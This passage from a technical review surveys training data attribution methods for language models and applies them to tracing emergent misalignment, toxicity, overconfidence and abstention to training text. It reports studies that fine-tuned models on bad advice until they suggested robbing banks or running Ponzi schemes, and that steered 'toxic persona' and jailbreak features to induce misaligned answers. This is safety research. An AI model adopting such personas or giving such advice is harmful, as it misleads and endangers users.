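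Quirke and colleagues compared the methods' accuracy by fine-tuning GPT-2 on encyclopedia text and retraining it 400 times on altered data. The rank correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.98 for MAGIC, 0.39 for SOURCE, 0.26 for EK-FAC and 0.18 for TrackStar. They attribute TrackStar's low correlation to compression. Normalisation probably also contributes, because the test adds up the scores of many examples and TrackStar discards the size of each effect.

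MAGIC is so accurate because it differentiates through every step of training. It is practical only for fine-tuning, because using it on pretraining would mean rerunning all of pretraining and then working backwards through it. The methods that need little enough compute to score a full corpus are the ones whose predictions matched the results of retraining least closely.

In *dattri-LLM*, Liu and colleagues report that their library processes text on average 3.2 times as fast as the fastest alternative and can run EK-FAC on a 110-billion-parameter model using four GPUs. Some of the larger gains come from compression, because two of the competing libraries used uncompressed curvature matrices. At that model size, the library processed 5.6 sequences per second, so a corpus of 5 trillion tokens would take about 55 years on the same four GPUs, or nearly 2 million GPU-hours.

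The choice of loss and the way token scores are combined may matter more than the Hessian. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught each one, and varied how many documents stated each fact. On one of their two tasks, TRAK found about 90% of the right documents when each fact had a single document and less than 10% when it had 50. EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents worded like the queries reduced TRAK's score to zero. Pretraining text has both problems, since it repeats common facts many times and contains many irrelevant documents with similar wording.

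Yu and colleagues traced the failures to individual tokens. Usually only a few words in a document carry the fact, and the other tokens drown them out when the scores are averaged over the document. The standard loss makes this worse. If $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct token, then

$$\nabla(-\log p) = (1-p)\,\nabla\!\left(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right).$$

When the model predicts a token with 99% confidence, the token's loss gradient is only 1% the size of its log-odds gradient, and the token that states a well-learned fact is likely to be one of these. Two changes address this: using the log-odds gradient directly, and averaging only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test with 50 documents per fact and added lookalikes, a plain dot product of gradients found 1% of the right documents. Using the log-odds gradient alone raised this to 35%, keeping only the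 top ten tokens alone raised it to 30%, and doing both raised it to 100%. Across the whole benchmark, the two changes together improved recall by 35 to 72 percentage points, with the smallest gain for TrackStar and the largest for the dot product.

Chang and colleagues had also tried the log-odds and seen hardly any difference. But they multiplied the factor $1-p$ back in, as TRAK does, which restores the ordinary gradient.

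Changing the loss also helped in an outside test. Yu and colleagues deleted the documents that each method ranked highest, retrained the model and measured how much factual accuracy fell. When they deleted the most documents, the fall grew from 8% to 40% for TRAK and, with both changes, from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC. Selecting the top tokens made little difference in this test.

All of this concerns facts taught in fine-tuning, with one-token answers. The log-odds gradient should take little compute to try on a pretraining corpus, and could retrieve documents whose gradients have shrunk because the model learned them so well. Selecting a few tokens is riskier for dispositions. If a habit comes from the tone of a whole conversation, the signal may be spread across all the tokens that this method would discard.

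### Who can run these methods

Most developers don't publish their pretraining corpora, so outsiders can't trace the behaviour of the most widely used models to their training text. Outsiders can still compute a score for any page, because the formula requires only the page's gradient. A high score for a C4 passage on a model with a secret corpus would mean that training on the passage would push the model towards the answer, but it wouldn't show that the model had been trained on it.

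Missing checkpoints also limit outsiders. Quirke and colleagues point out that the Llama and Qwen models come with only their final parameters. For these models, auditors can therefore apply methods that follow the path of training, such as SOURCE and MAGIC, only to fine-tuning they carry out themselves. Outsiders can't get even the final parameters of models that are available only through a company's website or API.

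The developers face none of these obstacles. A developer could score its own corpus and answer outside queries without releasing the text, though outsiders would have to trust its results. Independent researchers have to use models with open data, such as OLMo, where anyone can check a claim by looking up the documents. It is uncertain how far their findings apply to closed models.

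## Tracing emergent misalignment to web text

Emergent misalignment is especially hard to trace by looking for similar text, because the harmful answers have little in common with the fine-tuning examples that lead to them. Betley and colleagues, who discovered the effect in 2025, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions, and the model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

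Fine-tuning on bad advice has an even stronger effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of wrong answers about health, law, careers, car maintenance and other subjects. Each set made the model broadly misaligned. When a user asked the model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its first suggestions were to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme and counterfeit money.

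### Personas from pretraining

Wang and colleagues propose that the model could already imitate a villain before fine-tuning. Pretraining text includes the words of many people and fictional characters, some of them cruel or dishonest, and a model has to learn how they talk to predict this text well. Fine-tuning on bad car advice favours any change that makes such advice more likely. One such change is to sound more like a character who would give it, and that character would also give bad advice on other subjects, such as recommending a bank robbery.

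The evidence comes from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that expresses a model's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction, called a feature, tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text. Wang and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million features, of which 64 could be active on any token, on the GPT-4o base model's activations as it processed pretraining documents. They then looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice.

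Ten of these features strongly controlled misalignment. Adding a feature's direction to the activations, which researchers call steering, made the ordinary GPT-4o give harmful answers, and subtracting it made misaligned versions behave better. The strongest, which the researchers named the "toxic persona", responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters. Several others respond to sarcasm.

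The dictionary came from the base model, so these directions must have existed before any fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers also made a model broadly misaligned. A reward is a single number and contains far less information than a written example, so the training probably brought out something the model had already learned.

### Which fine-tuning examples push the trait

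Attribution within the fine-tuning set can at least identify the examples that contribute most. *Concept Influence* adapts the influence function for this purpose. Instead of using the loss on one answer, it measures how strongly a direction $v$, which stands for a trait such as "evil", is present in the model's activations $a(x,\theta)$ on a test prompt and answer $x$:

$$f_v(\theta) = v^\top a(x,\theta), \qquad I_v(z_m) = -\nabla f_v(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_m,\theta^*).$$

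The paper's formula differs from the ordinary influence function only in what it measures and in dropping the minus sign. It therefore takes about as long to compute, at 1,170 seconds for 1,000 examples compared with 1,161 for the ordinary version, excluding the time to fit the Hessian.

The speed gains come from two approximations that drop the Hessian and the parameter gradients and simply compare activations. If $y$ is the training answer to a prompt $p$ and $y'$ is the model's own answer, they are

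$$v^\top\big[a(p,y) - a(p,y')\big] \qquad\text{and}\qquad v^\top a(p,y).$$

Projection difference, the version with the subtraction, took 142 seconds, mostly because the model has to write its own answers. The vector filter, which leaves out the subtraction, took 57 seconds, about a twentieth of the time an influence function took. Apart from a constant, the vector filter is the same kind of score as Rosser and Lee's probe.

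In the main tests, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, on four datasets, each half harmful and half harmless. The harmful halves contained extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and mistaken solutions to maths problems. The researchers then deleted the highest-scoring examples, retrained the model, and had a judge model rate how evil its answers were. On all four datasets, removing examples by the concept-based score made the answers less evil than removing them by ordinary influence functions did. The vector filter sometimes failed completely on the maths mistakes, which don't look evil at all.

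Training on only the top-scoring tenth or fifth of the insecure-code data raised the evil score from around 1 to around 10 on a 100-point scale. The paper treats this as a sign that a few examples cause most of the effect. But half of the full dataset was harmless, so training on a random selection of only the insecure code might also have raised the score.

For a question about revenge, the researchers also grouped the training examples by the features they activate. Ordinary influence functions ranked groups about legal terms, tax relief and food highly, apparently because the model's answer had digressed to identity checks and free speech law. The concept-based score ranked groups about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime highly. The paper reports that the top group under the concept-based score scored nearly 2,000 times as high as the top group under ordinary influence functions. That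 ratio means little, because one score measures a change in an activation and the other a change in a loss.

The fast methods also did well on real data. Fine-tuning a base model on OpenAssistant, a set of conversations written by volunteers, raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% of examples that the vector filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score but an evil score of 0.8.

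In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) tested whether some harmful examples matter more than others. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, with no harmless ones mixed in, and about 45% of the model's answers were misaligned. Deleting a random fifth of the examples made little difference. Deleting the fifth with the highest EK-FAC scores lowered the rate to about 40%, and deleting the fifth with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%. They retrained 12 times for each deletion, so these differences are more reliable than those in Rosser and Lee's test with financial advice, which used single runs.

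A random 5% of the examples, about 300, produced as much misalignment as the full set. So although high-scoring examples affect the model more than others do, hardly any single example is necessary.

### What these scores leave out

Scores of this kind can show which examples push a given model towards a trait, but they can't explain why bad career advice should push it towards evil at all. They measure each example's marginal contribution, given the representation of evil the model already has.

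Fine-tuning many models on the same data might show what the base model contributes, but results differ between studies. Paulo and colleagues found that every model they tried, from about 1 to 14 billion parameters, became misaligned, although the most influential examples differed between models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, and mostly in models above 200 billion parameters. It also reports that stopping fine-tuning early usually avoids misalignment.

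Differences in measurement could explain much of this disagreement. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) warn in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that misalignment rates depend on the test questions, the judge and the thresholds, and that the usual tests can count a loss of ability as misalignment. Comparing rates across studies is therefore a poor way to find out what pretraining contributed.

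### Persona features in four open models

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the source of the personas in web text. They began by finding the relevant features in four open chat models. They fine-tuned each model on harmful medical, legal or security advice, and separately on good advice about the same subject. Then they compared how active each feature was in the two versions:

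$$\Delta_i = Z_i^{\text{mis}} - Z_i^{\text{align}},$$

where $Z_i$ is feature $i$'s average activation over 44 prompts that tend to draw out misalignment. Features that merely respond to medical language should rise equally in both versions and cancel out.

Most of the 200 features with the largest increases in activation had no obvious connection to misalignment. Vetter and colleagues read short descriptions of the features and picked about 30 candidates per model, favouring those about jailbreaks (prompts designed to make an assistant ignore its rules), manipulation, role-play and sarcasm. Features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity became less active.

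They then steered the aligned models with each candidate at various strengths. At each strength, a judge model graded 240 answers, 30 to each of eight questions. An answer counted as misaligned only if it was also reasonably coherent. Vetter and colleagues considered only strengths at which at most 10% of answers were incoherent. About a fifth of the candidates made the models misaligned.

| Model | Top feature for steering | Misaligned answers under steering | Highest rate after harmful fine-tuning |
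|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Moralising about gender roles | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Propagandistic praise | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Machiavellian strategist | 16.3% | 26.7% |

The last column uses the paper's results for each subject. The paper's summary gives lower rates for Llama (22.9%) and Qwen (24.6%), which would put steering slightly ahead of fine-tuning for Llama.

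The 62% is the best result from many combinations of feature and strength, so a repeat would probably give a somewhat lower figure. But it is far too high to be a general side effect of steering. Vetter and colleagues steered the other three models with 50 random features each, drawn from those that had risen most. On average, the best coherent misalignment rate was 0.2% or less, compared with 2% to 5% for the hand-picked candidates.

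Steering could also reduce misalignment. After harmful medical training, subtracting a feature for "megalomaniacal declarations" lowered Gemma 2's misalignment from 27.5% to 0.4%, and strengthening a feature for the assistant's role lowered Llama's from 22.9% to 1.7%.

These results show that the features existed before the harmful fine-tuning, but not that they formed in pretraining. All four models had already been fine-tuned as chat assistants, which may have included training to refuse jailbreaks. Gemma 3's top feature responds to attempts to turn the assistant "uncensored" or "evil", so it could come as much from that training as from web pages. The GPT-4o features don't have this problem, because their dictionary came from the base model.

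### One million web documents

Vetter and colleagues next took 23 of the features that had caused misalignment and looked for web text that activates them. They used a million web pages from OLMo 3's pretraining data, sampled equally from 24 topics. The score of a page $y$ for feature $i$ is the feature's average activation over the page's tokens:

$$Z_i(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t a_i(y_t).$$

This method retrieves pages by how strongly they activate a feature. Unlike an influence function, it uses no gradient or Hessian and doesn't estimate how training on a page would change the model. For example, one of Llama's features responds to descriptions of abusive relationships. A survivor's account of abuse could activate it strongly, but training on that account might make the model better at helping victims.

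The pages are also only a stand-in for the real training data, which the developers of these four models don't publish. Vetter and colleagues argue that the real corpora are probably similar because they also rely heavily on web crawls, but the method can only suggest what kind of text may have shaped a feature. The search took several days per model, and about eight days for Gemma 3.

Among each feature's top 1,000 pages, the same kinds of content kept recurring:

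- **Villains.** These were descriptions of fictional characters and role-play about manipulation and domination, often from fan sites.
- **Control and harm.** Some pages contained language of submission or coercion. Others were first-person accounts of abuse, or reports by vigilantes who presented violence as self-defence.
- **Mockery.** Features for sarcasm responded to ironic and scornful writing on almost any subject, much of it from blogs and opinion pieces.

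The sarcasm results suggest that filtering by topic would miss some of the relevant text. For some features, no single topic accounted for more than 10% of the top pages.

As a check, Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the top 1,000 pages for one feature at a time. The feature became more active in 21 of 23 cases. This fits the idea that such pages could have strengthened the feature in pretraining. A comparison with random pages would make the result more convincing, since any web text might shift some of these features.

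### Training on the retrieved text

In the last experiment, Vetter and colleagues tested whether the retrieved pages could themselves cause emergent misalignment. For one feature in each of Gemma 3, Gemma 2 and Llama, they took the 50,000 highest-ranked pages. Language models scored these pages for quality and harmful content and wrote a user question to fit each one. The 1,000 best question-page pairs became the training set.

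There were two main versions of this set. In the reformatted version, GPT-4o-mini removed menus, adverts and other web clutter but kept the human author's content and tone. In the synthetic version, GPT-4o-mini used each page only as inspiration for a new question and answer, with instructions not to soften the content or add warnings. The table compares the two Gemma models after training on 1,000 examples at the same learning rate. The last row shows results for the original harmful medical advice, which had 5,400 examples.

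| Training text | Gemma 3, misaligned | Gemma 3, incoherent | Gemma 2, misaligned | Gemma 2, incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved pages, reformatted | 4.58% | 32.08% | 2.29% | 73.33% |
| Random pages | 1.67% | 37.08% | 3.75% | 66.25% |
| Synthetic pairs from retrieved pages | 10.42% | 9.58% | 6.25% | 16.25% |
| Synthetic pairs from random pages | 3.96% | 8.75% | 3.75% | 9.17% |
| Harmful medical advice | 35.00% | 5.42% | 27.50% | 7.08% |

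The 4.58% was the highest rate that reformatted pages produced in any model. Lower learning rates reduced the incoherence in some cases, but then hardly any answers were misaligned. Synthetic pairs worked much better, even when they were made from another model's pages. When Gemma 2 trained on pairs made from Gemma 3's pages, 10.83% of its answers were misaligned and only 5% were incoherent.

Pairs based on retrieved pages also led to more misaligned answers than pairs based on random ones. Across the four direct comparisons, which covered two models and two learning rates, the odds of a misaligned answer were 2.3 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 3.5). Vetter and colleagues caution that the true uncertainty is larger, because each result comes from one training run and only eight questions.

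They conclude that the content of the retrieved pages contributes most of the effect. However, those pages had passed a filter that favoured harmful content, and the random pages apparently had not. The filter also chose from the top 50,000 pages, but by around rank 30,000 a feature's average activation had already fallen to between a third and a fifteenth of its level in the top 1,000, so many of the final pages may have activated the feature only weakly. Comparing the retrieved pages with the most harmful pages from a random sample would show whether the persona feature adds anything to an ordinary search for harmful text.

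### Binding a persona or writing new advice

Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning binds a persona from pretraining to the assistant's role rather than creating a new one. On this reading, the model learns that the assistant is a villain from answers the assistant gives in a villain's voice, while a story about a villain just teaches it about villains. This would explain why web pages fail where question-and-answer pairs succeed. It also fits the evidence from reinforcement learning and the finding that 300 examples of bad career advice were enough.

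Vetter and colleagues leave open whether the question-and-answer format or something about text written by language models makes the difference, since the synthetic pairs changed both at once. The reformatted pages also came with a user question, so the format alone can't be sufficient, but a page cleaned up by GPT-4o-mini may still not read like an assistant's answer. They propose testing answers that people write in the assistant's format.

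A simpler possibility is that GPT-4o-mini added harmful content of its own. It was told to answer a user in the tone of a dark or violent page, without warnings, which is likely to produce bad advice. The synthetic set might then work for the same reason as the original medical advice, and the web page might supply little more than a subject.

The web pages may also have failed because they disrupted the models too much. Wang and colleagues saw something similar when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers written by people. Misalignment appeared only alongside incoherence, harmful datasets were barely worse than harmless ones, and the toxic persona feature stayed fairly inactive. Having GPT-4o rewrite the answers slightly reduced both misalignment and incoherence. They suspect the cause is training on text unlike what the model would write itself, and they consider this a different effect from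 emergent misalignment.

This disruption also makes the misalignment rates hard to compare, because an incoherent answer can't count as misaligned. Among Gemma 2's coherent answers, about 9% were misaligned after training on the retrieved pages, 11% after random pages and 7% after synthetic pairs from the retrieved pages. By this measure, the synthetic pairs don't produce more misalignment in Gemma 2, though they still do in Gemma 3, at about 12% against 7%. The figure for random pages suggests that many of these misaligned answers result from damage to the model rather than from the model adopting a villainous character.

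The persona account is still the best explanation of why narrow training has such broad effects. The evidence that GPT-4o's base model already contained the relevant features is fairly strong, but the evidence linking those features to particular kinds of web page is much weaker. Vetter and colleagues didn't have the compute to test that link directly by removing such pages from pretraining, or adding more of them, and then repeating the harmful fine-tuning.

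### Where stated confidence comes from

Overconfidence is less dramatic than emergent misalignment, and it has been easier to study in models whose training data are public. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, asked several OLMo models nearly 5,000 factual questions, then asked each model for the probability that its answer was right. They wanted to know whether the stated probability depended more on training text about the question or on text about expressing confidence.

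For each question, they used BM25 to find ten documents that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that shared words with the request for a probability and the model's reply. They did this separately for the pretraining data and the later training data, which included fine-tuning examples and preference pairs. They scored each document by the cosine similarity between its gradient and the query's, without a Hessian. The next table shows their results as the share of comparisons in which a document about the question outscored one about confidence.

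| Model | Pretraining documents | Later training data |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 53% | 55% |
| OLMo2-7B | 53% | 63% |
| OLMo2-13B | 43% | 44% |

In the largest model, text about confidence scored higher more often, at both stages. Xia and colleagues take this as a sign that the model may have learned to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified. The highest-scoring document does not always match the overall result. For OLMo-7B, text about the question scored higher in slightly more comparisons overall, but the top document for more than half of the questions was pretraining text about confidence.

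The scores may not measure where the model's stated confidence comes from. When Xia and colleagues removed the stated probability from the query, the results barely changed. In OLMo2-13B, for example, the ratio of wins to losses for pretraining documents about the question went from 0.75 to 0.74. They consider this evidence that the method is robust, but a score that is nearly the same without the number it is supposed to explain probably depends mostly on the wording of the question and the request. Scoring the difference between a reply of 0.9 and a reply of 0.5 would isolate the confidence better.

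## Testing influence scores by retraining

An influence score predicts how the model would change if the training data were different, so the decisive test is to change the data, retrain the model and compare the results. Other checks are less conclusive. A top-ranked document can look relevant merely because it shares a subject with the query, and the extra training step that Chang and colleagues used tests only the finished model.

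Researchers rarely run this test at scale because it requires many retrained models. Two runs on the same data differ by chance, usually by much more than a single document could change the result. If removing a document shifted some measurement by a tenth of its standard deviation between runs, an experiment would need about 1,600 runs with the document and 1,600 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the shift. The models that Tice and colleagues pretrained took about 20,000 GPU-hours each, so testing one document this way would take more than 60 million GPU-hours. Researchers therefore retrain small models, or change so much data at once that they can detect the effect despite the variation between runs.

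### Grammar with a known source

Sindlinger and colleagues chose properties that a search could find in a corpus, so they knew in advance which sentences should have taught them. Four of these were grammatical patterns, which they tested with pairs of correct and incorrect sentences:

- quantifiers after "there": "There are few cars", not "There are all cars"
- reflexive pronouns: "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself"
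- wh-islands, which concern word order in questions: "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?"
- negative polarity items, words such as "anymore" that need a negation or something similar: "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore"

For each pattern, the researchers trained one GPT-2-type model on a full corpus and another from scratch on the same corpus without the sentences that contain the pattern. The corpora ranged from 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, and the models had 125 million or 356 million parameters. The researchers kept the test pairs that the model trained on the full corpus got right and the other model got wrong. The removed sentences are the likely source of the correct answers on these pairs, so a good influence score should rank them high.

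They scored each of 5 million sampled sentences by its influence on the correct sentence minus its influence on the incorrect one. They compared gradient similarity (which uses no Hessian), TrackStar, and K-FAC (EK-FAC without the eigenvalue correction). The table shows the results for 5.6 billion tokens. The last four columns give the share of the ten highest-scoring sentences that contained the pattern.

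| Pattern | Accuracy, full corpus | Accuracy, pattern removed | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% | Below K-FAC |
| Negative polarity items | 86.0% | 54.0% | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% | Below K-FAC |
| Wh-islands | 58.7% | 44.5% | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% | About level with K-FAC |
| Reflexive pronouns | 75.0% | 49.9% | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% | 100% |

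K-FAC outperformed the other two influence methods on every pattern. The patterns are so rare that a random ranking would score much lower than any of these figures. BM25, the word search, scored perfectly on reflexives, but this means little because the two sentences in a pair differ only in the pronoun, and a word search looks for that pronoun.

Most of the other sentences that K-FAC ranked in the top ten were indirectly relevant. "The boy hurt his knee", for instance, also links a boy with a masculine pronoun. It's hard to tell how much these sentences contributed. Accuracy on reflexives fell to chance without the direct examples, which suggests that the indirect ones weren't enough. But the filter had removed the reflexive pronouns, so the second model was choosing between words it had hardly seen.

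Of the sentences K-FAC found that did contain the pattern, most also had the same key word as the query (96% for reflexives and 79% for negative polarity items).

The ranking for reflexives and negative polarity items was much worse when it used only the correct sentence. This supports scoring a behaviour against its opposite, such as refusing shutdown against consenting to it.

Errors in the filter make the wh-island figures less reliable. In a hand check of 100 sentences, 38% of those the filter flagged didn't contain the pattern, and it missed 38% of those that did. Some of K-FAC's apparent misses could therefore be hits, and vice versa.

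The details of the calculation also change the ranking. Sindlinger and colleagues compared the query batching used by Grosse and colleagues with two versions that compress the training gradients. The rank correlation between batching and the other versions was only 0.20 to 0.75, while the correlation between K-FAC and EK-FAC was at least 0.97 when they were applied in the same way. Yet batching was at most 6 percentage points behind the best version at finding the right sentences. This comparison used only 16 queries per pattern, but it suggests that two calculations can rank individual sentences differently and still be about equally good at finding the right kind.

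### Facts and the text that ranked instead

Facts were harder to remove from a model. Sindlinger and colleagues used statements about pairs of names, such as Warsaw and Poland, and kept those whose names appeared together in at least ten sentences. For the facts the full model knew, they removed every sentence containing both names, as well as sentences containing only one if that name was not too common. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 18.8% to 15.1% on the main corpus and from 20.5% to 17.3% for a model trained on Wikipedia.

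This left 52 facts on the main corpus, and 261 on Wikipedia, that only the full model got right. But only the model trained on less data got another 30 and 158 right, respectively. If chance produced those reversals, it probably produced a similar number in the expected direction, which would be more than half of the facts the researchers were trying to trace. The researchers suggest instead that removing sentences about Warsaw, for example, makes the model less likely to name it instead of Prague as the Czech capital. That may explain some of the reversals, but we can't tell how many from one training run per condition.

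At best, both names appeared in 35% of the ten top-ranked sentences on the main corpus and 26% on Wikipedia. TrackStar did best here, with K-FAC close behind. BM25 did worse when it used the contrast between right and wrong answers, because the two statements differ only in the answer, so the search returned any sentence that mentioned the answer. It did much better when it searched for the correct statement alone.

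In K-FAC's top ten for the Wikipedia model, 66% of the sentences mentioned only one of the two names and 19% mentioned both. About 22% were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." These fragments probably rank high because of normalisation, since dividing each gradient by its length gives a name more weight in a very short text. Other sentences stated the same relation for something else, such as the capital of a different country. Chang and colleagues had seen similar text rank high, but they didn't retrain. Here, retraining without the sentences that state a fact often left the model's answer unchanged, which makes it more plausible that models infer some answers from looser associations.

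### Deleting toxic documents

Toxicity is more like a disposition than a grammatical rule or a fact is, because it can appear in response to many different prompts. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) traced it in models they trained from scratch. They first tried the obvious approach on a 160-million-parameter Pythia model trained on a billion tokens of web text. They averaged the gradients of many toxic completions into one query, scored every training document against it with EK-FAC, deleted the highest-scoring documents and retrained.

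Deleting up to 10% of the documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half reduced it by 33%, but perplexity rose by 21% and accuracy on a word-prediction test fell by 13%. The comparison is with the original model, not with one trained after random deletion, so some of the reduction in toxicity may come from the model getting worse overall.

Coalson and colleagues give two reasons for the failure. The top documents were full of ordinary words and punctuation, which make a toxic completion more likely because they make almost any completion more likely. And a document can run to thousands of tokens, of which only a few are toxic, so one score for the whole document hides them. They addressed both problems by scoring each token $x_{ij}$ separately and subtracting the average gradient of non-toxic completions:

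$$S_{ij} = -(\bar g_{\text{tox}} - \bar g_{\text{safe}})^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(x_{ij},\theta).$$

They then selected tokens in the top 1% of scores, starting with the documents where such tokens were most concentrated, and added the tokens on either side. The selection stopped at 2% of the corpus. In the new training run, the model learned to predict the other tokens as usual, but the loss penalised it for giving the selected tokens a high probability:

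$$L_{\text{tox}} = -\sum_{j\notin T}\log p(x_j) + \lambda\sum_{j\in T}\log p(x_j).$$

Here $T$ is the set of selected tokens in a document and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda = 0$, the model doesn't learn to predict those tokens, and with $\lambda = 1$ it learns to avoid them. The next table gives the results for a 410-million-parameter model. Toxicity is the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 completions was toxic.

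| Treatment of the training data | Prompts with a toxic completion | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 20.80 |
| Penalise tokens with the highest ordinary influence scores | 43.4% | 21.04 |
| Delete text that a toxicity classifier flags | 33.4% | 20.60 |
| Ignore the tokens selected by the new score | 26.3% | 20.78 |
| Penalise the tokens selected by the new score | 8.5% | 21.88 |

The row in which the model ignores the selected tokens comes closest to testing attribution. Ignoring 2% of the tokens reduced toxicity by more than half without harming fluency. This was a larger reduction than deleting the text that a classifier flagged. A score computed on pretraining data can therefore find text that a broad behaviour depends on, at least when the behaviour has a recognisable vocabulary.

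The much larger drop from the penalty is weaker evidence about origins, because the penalty trains the model against toxicity instead of only leaving data out. Coalson and colleagues found signs of this in a model with a billion parameters. They computed the direction in its activations that separates toxic from non-toxic prompts, then pushed the activations the opposite way. This lowered toxicity in the ordinary model but raised it to the maximum in the penalised model, which had apparently learned to actively suppress toxic text. For this larger model, the penalty cut the share of prompts with a toxic completion from 59.1% to 6.5%, but perplexity rose from 18.74 to 22.22.

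Tokens selected with the 160-million-parameter model worked about as well for training the larger ones. Ruis and colleagues had found almost no agreement between the document scores of two models, but their scores were for single answers. Averaging over thousands of toxic completions and selecting 20 million tokens probably gives a more stable result. Using the small model, along with other speed-ups, reduced the time to score a billion tokens on one H100 GPU from 145 hours to 7.5. Matlin and colleagues point out that every model trained on the same slice of web text, so it's still unclear whether the selection rule would work on a new corpus, or whether it would beat a token classifier that needs little compute, given the compute the influence calculation takes.

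### Rewriting influential examples

Penalising a token changes its effect on training, whereas deleting it only removes that effect. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* compares these two kinds of change on fine-tuning data. The behaviour studied was abstention, in which the model declines to answer a question that has no reliable answer. The researchers used four open models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters, ranked the fine-tuning examples with EK-FAC, and took 2.5% of the data from each end of the ranking. They then retrained each model after deleting those examples, doubling their weight, or keeping the prompts and replacing the answers.

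Deleting or doubling examples had weak effects that sometimes went the wrong way, and other weights produced no consistent pattern, even though influence scores are supposed to predict the effects of these changes. Replacing the answers with abstentions made the models abstain more, and replacing them with direct answers made them abstain less. Both effects were larger than those from rewriting the answers to randomly chosen prompts, and the contrast was similar for safety refusals.

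So the ranking was informative, but more about which prompts matter than about what would happen without the examples. Google DeepMind's results with Gemini fit this, since swapping answers worked and dropping prompts didn't. The implications for pretraining data are less clear because a web page has no separate answer to rewrite, and nobody appears to have tried the same comparison on a pretraining corpus.

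### Unfinished training and many minima

Influence functions assume that training has reached a unique minimum, but pretraining stops well before that. Defenders reply that the scores still describe a slight change to the trained model, which the proximal Bregman response function formalises. Sindlinger and colleagues' results offer some practical support, because K-FAC still found many of the right sentences even though their models made only one pass through the data. But someone who asks where a disposition came from is asking a different question, namely what would have happened if the model had been trained without the text from the start.

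The loss of a neural network is also non-convex, meaning that it has many valleys, and training without a text might lead to a different one. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, offer a defence that doesn't need a single valley. They follow how the effect of giving a text less weight builds up during training. In simplified form, if $r_t$ is the shift in the parameters after $t$ steps, then

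$$r_{t+1} = (I - \eta H)\,r_t + \eta\,\nabla L(z_m,\theta).$$

Each step shrinks the existing shift a little and adds a new contribution from the text. If training stays in a region where $H$ is stable and positive, the shrinkage and the new contributions eventually balance, and the shift settles at $H^{-1}\nabla L(z_m,\theta)$, the value the influence function gives. This holds even if the loss has other minima, provided training has spent long enough in this region.

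That condition is hard to meet. Along a direction with curvature $h$, the shift after $K$ steps is a fraction $1 - e^{-\eta Kh}$ of its final value. With $\eta K = 4$ and $h = 0.01$, that is only 4%. The defence therefore works best for directions that the data constrain tightly and worst for the many that they barely constrain, where damping has to compensate for the incomplete shift.

### Variation between runs and group effects

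Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that attribution should predict changes in the whole range of models that the same data can produce, instead of treating the differences between runs as a nuisance. In one small regression problem, removing one training point changed the average output the most. Removing a neighbouring point changed the average only modestly but had the largest effect on the range, making the outputs vary much more from run to run. They found similar effects among images of handwritten digits.

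This could matter for safety, because if a batch of documents made one training run in ten produce a dangerous model without affecting the others, the average change would be small. A score from a single model might miss the batch, and averaging over several models, as TRAK does, usually takes too much compute in pretraining. Mlodozeniec and colleagues' experiments are far smaller than language model training, so they have yet to show that their method can predict such risks at a realistic scale.

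Scores for single documents also don't add up to the effect of removing them as a group. For example, a model might be just the mean of 1,000 numbers, where the mean is 5 and 300 of the numbers are 9. The influence function estimates that deleting one 9 lowers the mean by 0.004, so deleting all 300 should lower it by 1.2. The true drop is 1.71, because each deletion leaves fewer numbers, so the next deletion changes the mean more. Redundant text can make the error even larger.

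Adding up influence scores can predict the results of retraining when the scores are accurate and the change to the training data is moderate. Quirke and colleagues tested this by adding up the scores of many fine-tuning examples. MAGIC's predictions matched retraining almost perfectly, while EK-FAC's did not, so EK-FAC's approximations caused much of its error. But MAGIC is impractical for pretraining, and removing the source of a disposition may require deleting far more text than any method based on small changes can handle.

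### Changing the pretraining text and then fine-tuning

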